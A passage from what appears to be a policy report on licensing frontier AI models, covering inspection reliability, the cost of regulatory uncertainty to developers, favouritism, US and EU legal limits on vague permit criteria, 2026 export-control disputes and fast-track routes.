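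Australian inspectors judged nursing homes on 31 criteria, including whether the home had a "homelike environment" and whether staff respected the residents' dignity. By 1986, American inspectors had more than 500 federal requirements, and in most states the state's own requirements brought the total to over a thousand. To test the Australian system, a senior nurse inspected each of about 50 homes at the same time as the government team, without discussing the criteria with them. For each criterion, she and the team decided whether the home met it, needed to take action or needed to act urgently. They gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes. For the total scores, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

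The American results were much worse. In one Wisconsin study, state and federal teams found 437 faults in 20 homes, but only 8% appeared on both lists. In Tennessee, a second team arrived after a one-day gap and cited only a quarter of the requirements that the first had. The best American result came from a study in New York and Massachusetts, where both teams cited 58% of the faults.

Comparing 88% with 8% exaggerates the Australian advantage, because the two figures measure different things. If two American teams each cited 20 out of 500 requirements, with five in common, only a quarter of each team's citations would match. But the teams would disagree about just 30 requirements and agree about the other 470, or 94%. Much of that agreement means little, since both teams may have passed the home on requirements they never checked. Agreement was harder to achieve in Australia, where fewer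 than half the homes met 12 of the 31 criteria and the raters agreed about failures as readily as about passes. The Australian advantage is therefore probably real.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite, who watched 103 inspections in the two countries, think the reason is that nobody can keep a thousand requirements in mind. One American inspector said her team used about 10% of the requirements repeatedly and most of them never. Inspectors tended to report faults in their own profession, such as nursing or pharmacy. Teams usually noticed a problem first and then searched for a numbered requirement to file it under, so the same problem could lead to no citations, one or three. More detailed rules gave the inspectors more discretion, because they could choose which ones to use.

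An Australian team could discuss the evidence for and against each of the 31 ratings, and then had to explain the ratings to the home's managers. The inspectors also asked the residents. Two inspectors who may never agree on what good food is can still agree on whether a home's residents like their food.

Precise rules also produce inconsistent decisions when they make no sense in a particular case. In Chicago, an inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which was against the regulations. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either would have caused distress, so he ignored the rule. He warned the managers that a colleague might enforce it.

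The test used only one nurse for each home and compared raters only within the same state. Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspect that there were serious inconsistencies between states, as one would expect if people who work together develop a shared interpretation, as the NIH panels did. There isn't much other evidence. A review published by the UK government found that few researchers had systematically compared regulation by goals with regulation by detailed rules, and that most real systems mix the two.

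An AI agency could copy parts of the Australian procedure by keeping its rubric short, making officials write down the evidence on every factor, and requiring them to explain each assessment to the developer. The eight deployment factors in the model bill are few enough for this. A rubric that grew to several hundred items after a few scandals would probably have the same problem as the American system.

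But nursing-home inspectors judge how people are living now, while an AI official has to predict what strangers will do with a model. She has no residents to ask, and she won't have seen hundreds of similar cases. In those ways her job is more like a grant reviewer's. She has an advantage over both because she can order more tests when two colleagues disagree about what a model can do.

### What applicants can foresee

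Even perfectly consistent officials can surprise an applicant. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers asked authors, who were judging work in their own field, how likely their papers were to be accepted. The median answer was about 70%, while the true acceptance rate was about 26%. When an author had one paper accepted and another rejected, the author had ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues.

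Australian nursing homes did much better. After inspections, Braithwaite and Braithwaite asked 410 directors of nursing to rate their own homes on the 31 criteria, and on average their ratings matched the inspectors' 92% of the time. The directors answered after the team had visited and may have picked up hints, so this figure may overstate how well they could have predicted the ratings beforehand. But 93% of the country's directors had attended a course on the criteria. Applicants can apparently learn to predict how officials will apply broad criteria if somebody teaches them what officials mean by them.

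### What a guess costs

A small model shows how uncertainty affects a developer's decision to build a model at all. Let p be the chance of getting a permit, V the value of releasing the model, C the cost of building it and s the amount spent on safety. If the developer has to pay C and s before it hears the decision, its expected gain is

G = pV − C − s

The developer should go ahead only if p, the chance of approval, is greater than (C + s)/V. For example, a model might be worth $1 billion if approved (V), cost $400 million to build (C) and need $100 million of safety work (s). The developer then breaks even at p = 0.5. It expects to gain $100 million if p is 0.6 and to lose $100 million if p is 0.4. If it makes the same mistake as the NeurIPS authors and believes p is 0.7 when it is 0.26, it expects to gain $200 million, but its actual expected loss is $240 million.

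Some of this loss comes from strictness, because a stricter agency refuses more applications. To isolate the cost of uncertainty, keep the approval rate at 60% but let the developer find out the answer before it spends anything. It then earns $500 million in the 60% of cases where the answer is yes and loses nothing in the rest, so its expected gain is $300 million instead of $100 million. The difference is the money it no longer wastes on models that can't get a permit:

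(1 − p)(C + s) = 0.4 × $500 million = $200 million

The same formula shows why the timing of the decision matters. If an official refuses a project at the planning stage, after the developer has spent $10 million, the expected waste is only $4 million. (Review fees add to the cost, and they can be large, as they are for nuclear reactors.)

The developer also loses money while it waits. If the model loses a fraction d of its value every month and the decision takes t months, the expected gain is

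G = pV(1 − dt) − C − s

At 5% a month, a six-month review reduces the value of the model from $1 billion to $700 million.

| Chance of a permit | Immediate decision | Decision after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | gain of $400 million | gain of $130 million |
| 60% | gain of $100 million | loss of $80 million |
| 40% | loss of $100 million | loss of $220 million |

If the chance is 60%, the project stops being worthwhile once the review takes longer than about three months and ten days. Short delays matter much less. At the same rate, a model would lose 3% of its value in 18 days, the length of the export controls on Fable 5, and about 2% in 13 days, the time between the preview and general release of GPT-5.6.

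The figure of 5% a month is invented, but delay costs money in other industries too. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, explains that device patents run from the date of filing, so a longer assessment leaves the maker with fewer years of protection. AI developers rely less on patents than on a lead over their competitors, which can disappear in months.

The calculation covers only the developer's money. When a developer decides not to build a model, the public loses the model's benefits if it would have been safe, and gains if it would have been dangerous. An unpredictable permit system won't reliably stop the dangerous projects. It is hardest on companies that can't survive one refusal, however good their safety work, while a large company can spread the risk over several models.

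### The first device of its kind

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, provides some of the best evidence on the delay and expense that regulatory uncertainty causes. In the United States, the first medical device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the next one, or roughly 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

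Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was and depended more on whether the applicant and the regulator knew what an application should look like. An earlier version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, which uses data from 1977 to 2007, reports that approval times for later devices fell by about 40% on average once the regulator had published what an application should contain and how it would be evaluated.

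Publishing guidance may not account for all of the improvement in approval times, because a regulator tends to write guidance after it has handled a few applications, when its staff are also more experienced. The data cover approval times, so they exclude devices that nobody developed because the process looked too uncertain.

The finding about novelty is encouraging for AI because every frontier model is new in some way. If novelty itself caused the delays, every developer would face the same kind of wait as the first device maker. An agency can shorten delays caused by paperwork by describing what a good application contains, even if it can't yet say how safe a model must be.

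### Too much precaution, or too little

So far the developer has spent a fixed $100 million on safety. In reality it chooses the amount, and uncertainty affects that choice as well. One might expect a nervous applicant to be more careful. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that it can also become less careful. (Their better-known article on the subject, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, appeared in 1986.)

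They consider a company that chooses how much risk x to impose on other people. More risk brings the company a benefit B(x) and causes other people harm L(x). A court will later set a limit on x, and if the company has exceeded it, the company pays for all the harm. When F(x) is the probability that x turns out to be over the limit, the company expects to end up with

B(x) − F(x)L(x)

Now take x\*, the level of risk that is best for society as a whole. If the company increases its risk slightly above that level, its expected payoff changes at the rate

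[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*)

L′ is how fast the harm grows as the risk increases, and F′ is how fast the chance of losing in court grows. The first term is the company's gain from harm it may never have to pay for, which tempts it to take too much risk. The second is its loss from a higher chance of having to pay for all the harm, which pushes it towards too much caution. Either term can be larger, even if the court is as likely to set the limit too high as too low.

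A developer that is refused a permit loses the value of the release rather than paying for harm, but the same two forces apply. The model in the earlier example is worth $1 billion. If the right amount of safety spending for society is $100 million, and the agency announces that a permit requires exactly that much, the developer spends $100 million.

Suppose instead that the bar could be anywhere between $50 million and $150 million, with every level equally likely. Each extra million then raises the chance of a permit by one percentage point, which is worth $10 million to the developer. The developer will therefore spend the full $150 million, although the last $50 million helps its application more than it improves safety.

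Finally, suppose the panels are so erratic that a developer with $20 million of safety work has a 60% chance of getting a permit and one with $100 million has a 64% chance. The extra $80 million raises the chance by four percentage points, which are worth only $40 million. The developer therefore spends $20 million, a fifth of what society wanted.

The incentive to invest in safety therefore depends on how much an additional dollar of safety work improves the odds of getting a permit. If an AI permit depended more on the judge than on the model, as NIH scores seemed to depend on the reviewer, the inconsistency would be unfair to applicants and give them less reason to make their models safe.

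The form of the penalty also affects how much precaution companies take. Calfee and Craswell find that if a company pays only for the harm above the limit, uncertainty can lead to too little precaution but never to too much. Uncertainty pushes companies towards too much precaution when they would lose a lot by narrowly missing the standard. Refusing a permit has this effect, because a developer that just misses the bar loses the whole value of the release. If the agency approved near misses with conditions, such as a limit on the number of users, developers would have less reason to overspend on precaution. Companies that dislike risk overspend more, so a small developer with one model would probably be the most cautious, if it applied at all.

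### Uncertainty as a deterrent

Some people will think frontier AI needs a little too much precaution, because developers who know the exact standard will do no more than meet it. American nursing homes are a good example. Managers there told Braithwaite and Braithwaite, "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." If inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, staff would wheel in residents who were asleep. In Australia, managers didn't know what evidence inspectors would look for, so they had to pay attention to how the residents were doing.

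The argument is right about gaming, but it is weaker on the level of precaution. An agency that wants developers to spend $150 million can announce that it requires $150 million. The developer in the example would then spend the same amount as it did under uncertainty, without having to guess. Many companies might prefer this. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, note that large, well-advised corporations often lobby for clearer criteria and will accept less favourable ones in return. In the example, a certain permit for $150 million of safety work gives the developer an expected gain of $450 million, against $100 million if it spends $100 million for a 60% chance of a permit. *Probabilistic Compliance*, which examines how companies actually take legal advice, also concludes that less uncertainty tends to make them comply more.

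Uncertainty helps most where the agency can't write down everything it wants. A developer that doesn't know which weaknesses officials will look for has a reason to search for all of them. This works only if the officials are good at finding weaknesses, since otherwise the developer learns that it can skip the search. The agency can still publish the standard for passing, as long as it keeps the test questions secret.

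## Favouritism and the legal limits on discretion

An official who keeps developers guessing about the pass mark costs them money even if she is honest. If she isn't, the same uncertainty lets her favour some companies over others. The argument from favouritism has three premises:

1. A vague criterion leaves room for an official to grant or refuse a permit for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.
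2. Outsiders can rarely prove that she did so, because her decision doesn't contradict any definite requirement.
3. Applicants know this, so they try to please her and avoid criticising her or her superiors.

If all three are true, vague criteria give officials power over companies even if no official abuses it. A chief executive who suspects that a critical interview could lose him a permit may well turn down the interview.

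Few people would dispute the first premise, but how much it matters depends on what tempts the official. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill addresses financial temptation. By Mowshowitz's account, senior officials couldn't own AI-related shares or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and they couldn't lobby for three years after leaving. These rules don't address political pressure, such as from a president who dislikes a company.

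The second premise has at least one exception. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked both measures in March. She thought they looked designed to punish Anthropic and called the label "likely both contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", according to KIOS's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). The Decoder's *Federal judge blocks Trump's ban on Anthropic AI models* quotes her calling this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that the government had punished the company for speaking.

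But Anthropic had unusually good evidence. The government normally reserves the label for foreign intelligence agencies and terrorists, so the judge could see that it didn't fit an American company. The two sides had also quarrelled in public, and the Pentagon could have solved its stated problem by ceasing to use Claude. If an official had instead refused Anthropic a permit because a new model wasn't "adequately safe", a judge would have had far less reason to suspect her, since every model has some weakness she could point to.

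The third premise is hard to test because a company that keeps quiet leaves no record of why. Anthropic sued over the supply chain label, but it was one of its customers, not Anthropic, that sued over the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. When asked about that suit, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working on the problem. We would expect this kind of behaviour if the premise were true, but Anthropic may have expected a negotiation to be faster than a lawsuit. It also wasn't completely silent, since it had publicly disputed the government's evidence.

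### A score for reputation

The model bill's reputation factor is the clearest test of the argument. Mowshowitz takes it as a sign that following the rules wouldn't entitle anyone to a permit. He warns that it could lead to refusing Elon Musk a permit, or to locking out newcomers in general.

Suppose the agency gives up to 80 points for safety plans and up to 20 for reputation, and the pass mark is 70. Two developers submit identical plans and get 60 points each for them. The official scoring the applications knows and likes one of the companies, so she gives it 15 points for reputation, and it passes with 75. The other is a start-up she has never heard of, so she gives it 5, and it fails with 65. The start-up can't show that its reputation score is wrong, because the agency hasn't said what earns a reputation point.

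The best defence of considering an applicant's past conduct is that it predicts compliance. Much of an AI permit application is promises to monitor the model, trace its users and shut it down if necessary. These promises do little good if the company won't keep them, and an official who ignores how it carried out its last plan is ignoring evidence of whether it will.

In an invented example, 10 out of 100 developers will break the conditions of their permits. Six of those 10 have a past violation on record, as do 9 of the 90 that will comply. A developer with a record then has a 40% chance (6 in 15) of breaking its conditions, compared with about 5% (4 in 85) for one without. The record is useful evidence, but most developers with one would still comply, so it is a better reason to inspect a company more often than to refuse it a permit.

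The strength of the defence depends on what the official may count as reputation. Violations that a court or agency has formally established are the easiest to defend against a charge of favouritism. The company had a chance to dispute the facts, the official can't invent them, and a judge can check whether she treated another company with the same record the same way. An official could still abuse the process earlier, by choosing whom to investigate. The agency could limit this by counting only violations that bear on safety and ignoring them after, say, five years.

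A comparison of a developer's earlier promises with its results would also survive. For example, an official could score the model bill's factor for forecasting capabilities by comparing a developer's old forecasts with its test results. Newcomers have no old forecasts, so the agency would have to give them a neutral score instead of a zero, or the factor would protect incumbents.

Incidents are harder to judge. One official might hold the Hugging Face break-in against OpenAI, while another might credit the company for investigating it and publishing what happened. If every reported incident lowers the score, developers have a reason to hide incidents. It would make more sense to lower the score only when a developer fails to report an incident or fix its cause.

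An official can't give any weight to a general impression of the company. The impression may well be informative, since experienced officials often notice that a company is evasive before they can prove anything. But the official can write down what made her suspicious, such as three late answers and a missing test log, and the company can then reply. If she can't name anything, she can't show that her impression isn't a grudge.

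### Fair notice, delegation and reasons

US law does surprisingly little to stop Congress from using vague permit criteria, as long as the permit isn't for speech.

The vagueness doctrine protects people from punishment under laws they couldn't have understood. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court applied it to the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator. The Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, but in 2004 it announced that a single one could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to programmes that had already aired, and the Court set aside its orders because the broadcasters had no fair notice. The Court said that people need to know what the law requires so that they can act accordingly. It also gave a reason close to the favouritism argument, that precise rules keep officials from enforcing the law in an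 arbitrary or discriminatory way.

The vagueness doctrine would most help AI developers that can't tell whether their models need a permit. They may commit a crime by guessing wrong, so they could challenge a vague rule about which models are covered. It would help less if a developer knows it needs a permit but not what will persuade the official, because that developer risks only a refusal. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village's licence requirement for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, partly because a business can ask what a term means before it acts.

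One federal appeals court has demanded more of licensing officials. In *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), Atlanta had refused a woman a licence for a liquor shop, and she claimed that the city had no criteria and let the politicians of each ward decide. The court held that if she was right, the city had to stop refusing licences this way until it adopted criteria that applicants could try to meet. A rubric without weights might satisfy even this test, because applicants could at least see what to work on, but unpublished criteria would be less likely to satisfy it.

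Later Supreme Court decisions make *Hornsby* harder to rely on. Since the 1970s, constitutional rights to a fair procedure have covered a benefit such as a licence only if the law entitles the applicant to it. Applicants usually have no such entitlement if an official may refuse as she sees fit, so a statute that gives officials more discretion can leave applicants with fewer procedural rights. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect few due process problems for AI permits, but they advise lawmakers to spell out what developers are entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

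When Congress delegates a decision to an agency, it also has to give the agency some guidance. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a statute for giving too little since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted 6–3 to uphold a telephone subsidy programme that lets the FCC collect "sufficient" contributions from phone companies. The majority thought "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum, because the FCC could collect no less and no more than the programme needed. S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, used the same word for AI safeguards and listed the risks they had to cover, so it would probably have passed this test. The model bill's longer list of factors would probably pass too.

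This helps an agency only if Congress has delegated authority to it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher agree with Bullock and colleagues that a permit regime for AI would need a new statute. They also worry that the usual procedures for making regulations are too slow for AI.

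Once a permit system exists, the most useful limit on the official is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a court set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The agency has to give reasons that fit the evidence and defend the decision in court with the reasons it gave at the time. A judge normally won't substitute her own opinion of a model's safety for the official's, but she can ask why the official refused one model after approving another with the same test results.

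The form of the criteria affects how useful this question is. An official who departs from a published pass mark has to explain why. But if the rubric has eight unweighted factors, two models will nearly always differ on at least one of them, and the official can say that this factor decided the matter. Judicial review is therefore effective against carelessness and obvious discrimination, but a patient official can get round it.

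### Permits for speech

The law is much stricter when a permit decides whether someone may speak. Lawyers call such a requirement a prior restraint, because it lets the government stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards.

In 1963, the minister Fred Shuttlesworth helped lead 52 people in an orderly civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama, without a permit. The city could refuse one on grounds of "public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience". In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a licensing law for speech must give officials narrow, objective and definite criteria, and that people may ignore a law that doesn't. Birmingham's list had eight items, as many as the deployment factors in the model bill, but a list isn't enough if an official can always find a ground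 for refusal in it.

*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988) is even closer to the favouritism argument. Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor decide who could put newspaper vending boxes on public property, on any terms he considered "necessary and reasonable". The *Plain Dealer* sued without applying for a permit, and the Court ruled for it by 4–3. The Court reasoned that without criteria, an official can make up a justification afterwards, a court can't easily tell whether he is censoring anyone, and newspapers may censor themselves to avoid displeasing him. The newspaper therefore didn't have to wait for a refusal or prove that the mayor had a bad motive.

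The procedure matters as well as the criteria. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required a decision within a short, fixed time and a prompt ruling by a judge, and it put the burden of proof on the censor. Later cases relaxed these requirements for permits that don't depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large events in parks, the Court dropped some of the *Freedman* procedure but still required adequate criteria to guide the official.

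| Question | If releasing a model is speech | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| How definite must the criteria be? | Definite enough to prevent censorship | Definite enough to carry out Congress's policy |
| Can a developer sue before applying? | Yes, if officials have no real criteria | Usually only after a refusal |
| How fast must the official decide? | Within a short, fixed time if content matters | By the deadline in the statute, if there is one |
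| What must the government show? | That the restriction serves an important or compelling interest | That its decision was reasonable |

The model bill would do badly under the speech rules because it has no pass mark, its 60 days are only a target, and a developer that loses has to bring the case to court itself. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz didn't take this very seriously, because he thinks Cato raises false alarms about every bill. Duffield could still be right about the permit process if a court decides that releasing a model is speech.

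The drafters seem to have expected a constitutional challenge. They included a clause asking judges to amend any unconstitutional part of the bill so that it reduces major security risks as far as the Constitution allows. Mowshowitz thinks all laws should have a clause like this. But American judges are usually reluctant to write new text for Congress. A court that found the scoring system unconstitutional would probably strike it down and leave Congress to write another.

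Mark and Scher are more optimistic about AI permits. They think courts would uphold a licensing regime even if the First Amendment protects AI models, but they assume the regime has clear criteria for approval. A holistic judgement based on an unweighted rubric doesn't provide clear criteria.

### Is releasing a model speech?

The nearest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a case about encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written called Snuffle in the 1990s, but the government required him to get an export licence. A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled 2–1 in his favour. It held that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech. The court found the requirement unconstitutional because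 officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was against national security or foreign policy interests, and applicants had no firm deadline for a decision or proper judicial review.

A few months later the court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then loosened its encryption rules, and the case ended without a new ruling on the question. The opinion in *Bernstein* is therefore not binding, although lawyers still cite its reasoning. The case closely parallels the events of June 2026, because the Commerce Department, which ran the encryption controls by 1999, also sent Anthropic the letter about Fable 5.

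Whether the reasoning extends to AI depends on which part of a model the permit covers. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss much as Bernstein's colleagues discussed Snuffle. They don't think it protects weights. Nobody can read trillions of parameters or use them to explain an idea to a colleague, so weights are more like object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The *Bernstein* panel left open whether object code is protected, rather than refusing to protect it as Mark and Scher say, so the case gives less support to either side than they suggest.

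Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a safety law restricts model weights for what they can do, not for any message they contain. Courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions, even for source code. Mark and Scher cite the prosecution of an engineer for exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, and limits on files for making untraceable "ghost guns".

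One argument on the other side is that a language model is itself a kind of expression. Another essay on the law website Lawfare calls language models "models of expressive activity" with a clear claim to the strongest protection, though it admits the point is contestable. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others took a milder position in a comment to the government, which Lawfare also discusses. They warned that courts might find export controls on publishing weights unconstitutional, citing the source code cases.

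The other argument is that the public has a right to receive information, including what an AI produces. Corbin Barthold makes this argument in a paper presented in TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, whose authors may have no rights under the US Constitution, so it may not matter that a chatbot has none either. On this view, the order against Fable 5 affected its users' rights as well as Anthropic's.

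The law professor Peter Salib rejects most of this. A chatbot can produce ideas that neither its maker nor its user has thought of or agreed with, so he thinks its answers are nobody's speech. But he accepts that the First Amendment still applies, though less strictly, when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. Mark and Scher also treat AI as a tool, but they think text a person creates with it counts as that person's speech.

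The argument about tools seems the most likely to succeed, because it doesn't require a judge to find that the weights express a message, and it would still bring in some of the speech rules. For example, a city could limit the noise from loudspeakers, but it couldn't let the mayor license them without any criteria. The government would respond by citing *Lakewood*, where the Court said that general laws, such as those requiring building permits, are rarely useful for censorship. An AI permit that depended only on cyber tests and protection against theft would look rather like a building permit. If it depended on the developer's reputation, or on whether a chatbot's answers were "responsible", it would look more like the newspaper-box permits that the mayor controlled in *Lakewood*.

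Even full protection wouldn't rule out AI permits. If a rule restricts speech because of its topic, the government must show that it serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think tests for help with biological weapons could face this requirement because they look at what the model writes, but they expect the government to have a fair chance of meeting it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban even training in the law for designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was close. Mark and Scher suspect that some judges would find loss of control too abstract a risk. If so, the Senate bill's short list of weapons and cyber risks would be easier to defend than the model bill's broader one.

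Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, describes the project in Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, as outside its team's expertise and a starting point for future work. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections. This is probably good advice even for a legislator who doesn't believe weights are speech, because protections such as clear criteria, a deadline and access to a judge would also reduce favouritism and guesswork. Adding them later would mean suspending the system while Congress rewrote it.

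### Suing over an export control

The US reviews of 2026 relied on export control law, where courts have the least power to review decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, so the Commerce Department doesn't have to ask for public comments on its rules, and a company can't ask a court to set aside an order as arbitrary.

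This made the June order harder to challenge than the supply chain label. Judge Lin could call the label "arbitrary and capricious" because the usual review applied. To challenge the export order, Anthropic would have had to argue that the department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. The second argument rarely succeeds. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company the department had blacklisted over alleged forced labour, tried it in Washington. In 2022 the appeals court there compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

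The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since export decisions often depend on secret intelligence and a foreign buyer could take delivery before a court ruled. These reasons are weaker when an order stops an American company from serving American customers, as the June order did in practice.

Legion makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It asked a judge in Washington to set aside the June order, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It said it had instantly lost its developers' main tool and couldn't make up for the loss later. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared the government could later treat OpenAI or any other developer the same way.

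The court never ruled on the order, because Legion dropped its claims days after the controls ended, as Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Speed favours the government in such cases. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to *License To Model*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, while Legion needed 11 days to file its suit. Judges can sometimes rule on an order that has already ended if the government is likely to repeat it, but someone must keep funding the lawsuit.

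*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, which the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed against four federal offices on 1 September. The suit seeks, under the Freedom of Information Act, the text of the voluntary review framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for the scheme. Rothrock gave a statement in support. The suit doesn't ask the court to decide whether the framework is lawful.

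On 30 October the government told the group that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold them all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report on a small AI news site. One of the records is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government says that three exemptions apply to it, for classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged internal documents. The third is an awkward fit for a finished framework that private companies are supposed to follow. Seven pages may be too few for detailed criteria on every kind of risk, although the government could keep those in a separate document.

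In an October 2026 essay for the Cato Institute, Londono criticises the secrecy as part of a broader complaint. AI companies have taken on more and more duties, but nobody has defined the government's role. It isn't clear which agency checks whether a company keeps its commitments, or what counts as breaking them. The government doesn't have to publish its reasons or allow an appeal. Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Londono thinks a president could use this power against a company whose chatbot he considers "too woke", and call it a safety problem.

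Londono goes too far in claiming that a company cannot go to court. Anthropic sued in March and won a temporary order, and a company can bring constitutional claims even against an export control. But it would have to show why the official acted, and the official doesn't have to publish her reasons. The March case might have ended differently if the Pentagon had kept its reasons private.

Calling the framework voluntary may not help the government. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors were legally free to ignore the lists, but the Supreme Court looked at how the scheme worked in practice and found it unconstitutional. An AI developer could make a similar argument about Michael's remark, but would first have to persuade the court that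 releasing a model is more like selling a book than selling a machine.

### Permit criteria in EU law

European law restricts vague permit criteria for ordinary businesses as well as for speakers. In the leading case, Spain required shipping companies to get authorisation before running ferry services to and between its islands, and the companies' association, Analir, challenged this. In 2001 the European Court of Justice ruled that a country may require such authorisation only if it uses objective, non-discriminatory criteria that companies know in advance, so that officials can't use their discretion arbitrarily. Companies must also be able to challenge a refusal.

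Article 10 of the EU's Services Directive of 2006 turned this into a general rule. The criteria for authorising a service must be clear and unambiguous, objective, proportionate and public in advance, and officials must give full reasons for a refusal. An unexplained score for reputation would almost certainly fail. A criterion based on a definite fact about an applicant's past could pass, because in *Analir* the Court allowed Spain to require that shipowners have no tax or social security debts, as long as the requirement applied to everyone alike.

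Neither rule would necessarily apply to an AI permit. The EU's AI Act doesn't require a permit for general-purpose models, and it limits what member states can add on their own. Suppose France required developers to get a permit before offering a chatbot. The directive would apply to companies established in the EU, so an American developer would probably have to rely on a European subsidiary. France would have to publish clear criteria and show that inspecting the chatbot after its release would come too late. This would be easier to show for an open-weight model than for one that runs only on the developer's own servers.

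If the EU itself created the permit, the directive wouldn't apply, because it binds the member states and not the EU's own lawmakers. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still give applicants a right to reasons and to a court, but it has no list of requirements as specific as the one in Article 10. A permit created on security grounds could also avoid the directive. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, officials must take account of "all relevant considerations" when they decide on a licence. A European order modelled on the June letter could therefore use criteria nearly as open as the American ones.

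The Services Directive also normally treats an application as approved if the authority doesn't answer by its deadline. A country can set a different rule when the public interest is strong enough, and it surely would for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

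## Fast-track routes

Most permit systems offer a fast-track route, which replaces the full review with a shorter or lighter application for cases that officials presume carry little new risk. In the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, the fast-track application is a form of less than two pages. According to Mowshowitz, the bill's examples of what should qualify include self-driving cars, image generators, search engines, tools for navigation and mineral prospecting, and systems that recommend products, detect fraud, or forecast the weather or the economy.

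He thinks the list starts well and gets worse. The bill mentions that image generators typically take no more than thirty words, but he points out that people can do alarming things with thirty words. The "search engines" entry is also out of date. Google now answers many searches with its Gemini models, so a developer could call a frontier chatbot a search engine without technically lying.

The bill's critics and drafters disagreed about whether it would burden harmless systems. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson warned that the new agency would govern AI "from weather forecasting to weapons". The drafters' director replied that the bill "explicitly exempts" weather models (Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*). If Mowshowitz reads the bill correctly, a developer on the fast-track list must still submit a form, which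 is much less of a burden than a full application but is not an exemption.

### Five arrangements with one name

People use "fast track" for at least five arrangements, and each drops a different part of the review.

| Route | What the developer does | What drops out | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nothing | The whole review | A dangerous system escapes review and the agency never hears of it |
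| Short form | Describes the system briefly | The official's check of the evidence | The description is false or mistaken |
| Similarity to an approved product | Compares the new system with an older one | Independent proof of safety | Small differences add up, or the older system was never safe |
| Earlier attention | Talks to reviewers early and skips the queue | The wait, but none of the tests | Reviewers hurry, or get too close to the developer |
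| Advance approval of changes | Gets approval for a plan, then updates without asking | A new application for each update | An update does something nobody foresaw |

An exemption saves companies the paperwork but leaves the agency without a list of the systems it has let through. Requiring a short form gives the agency that list, even if nobody reads the forms carefully, so it can later pick some of the systems to test.

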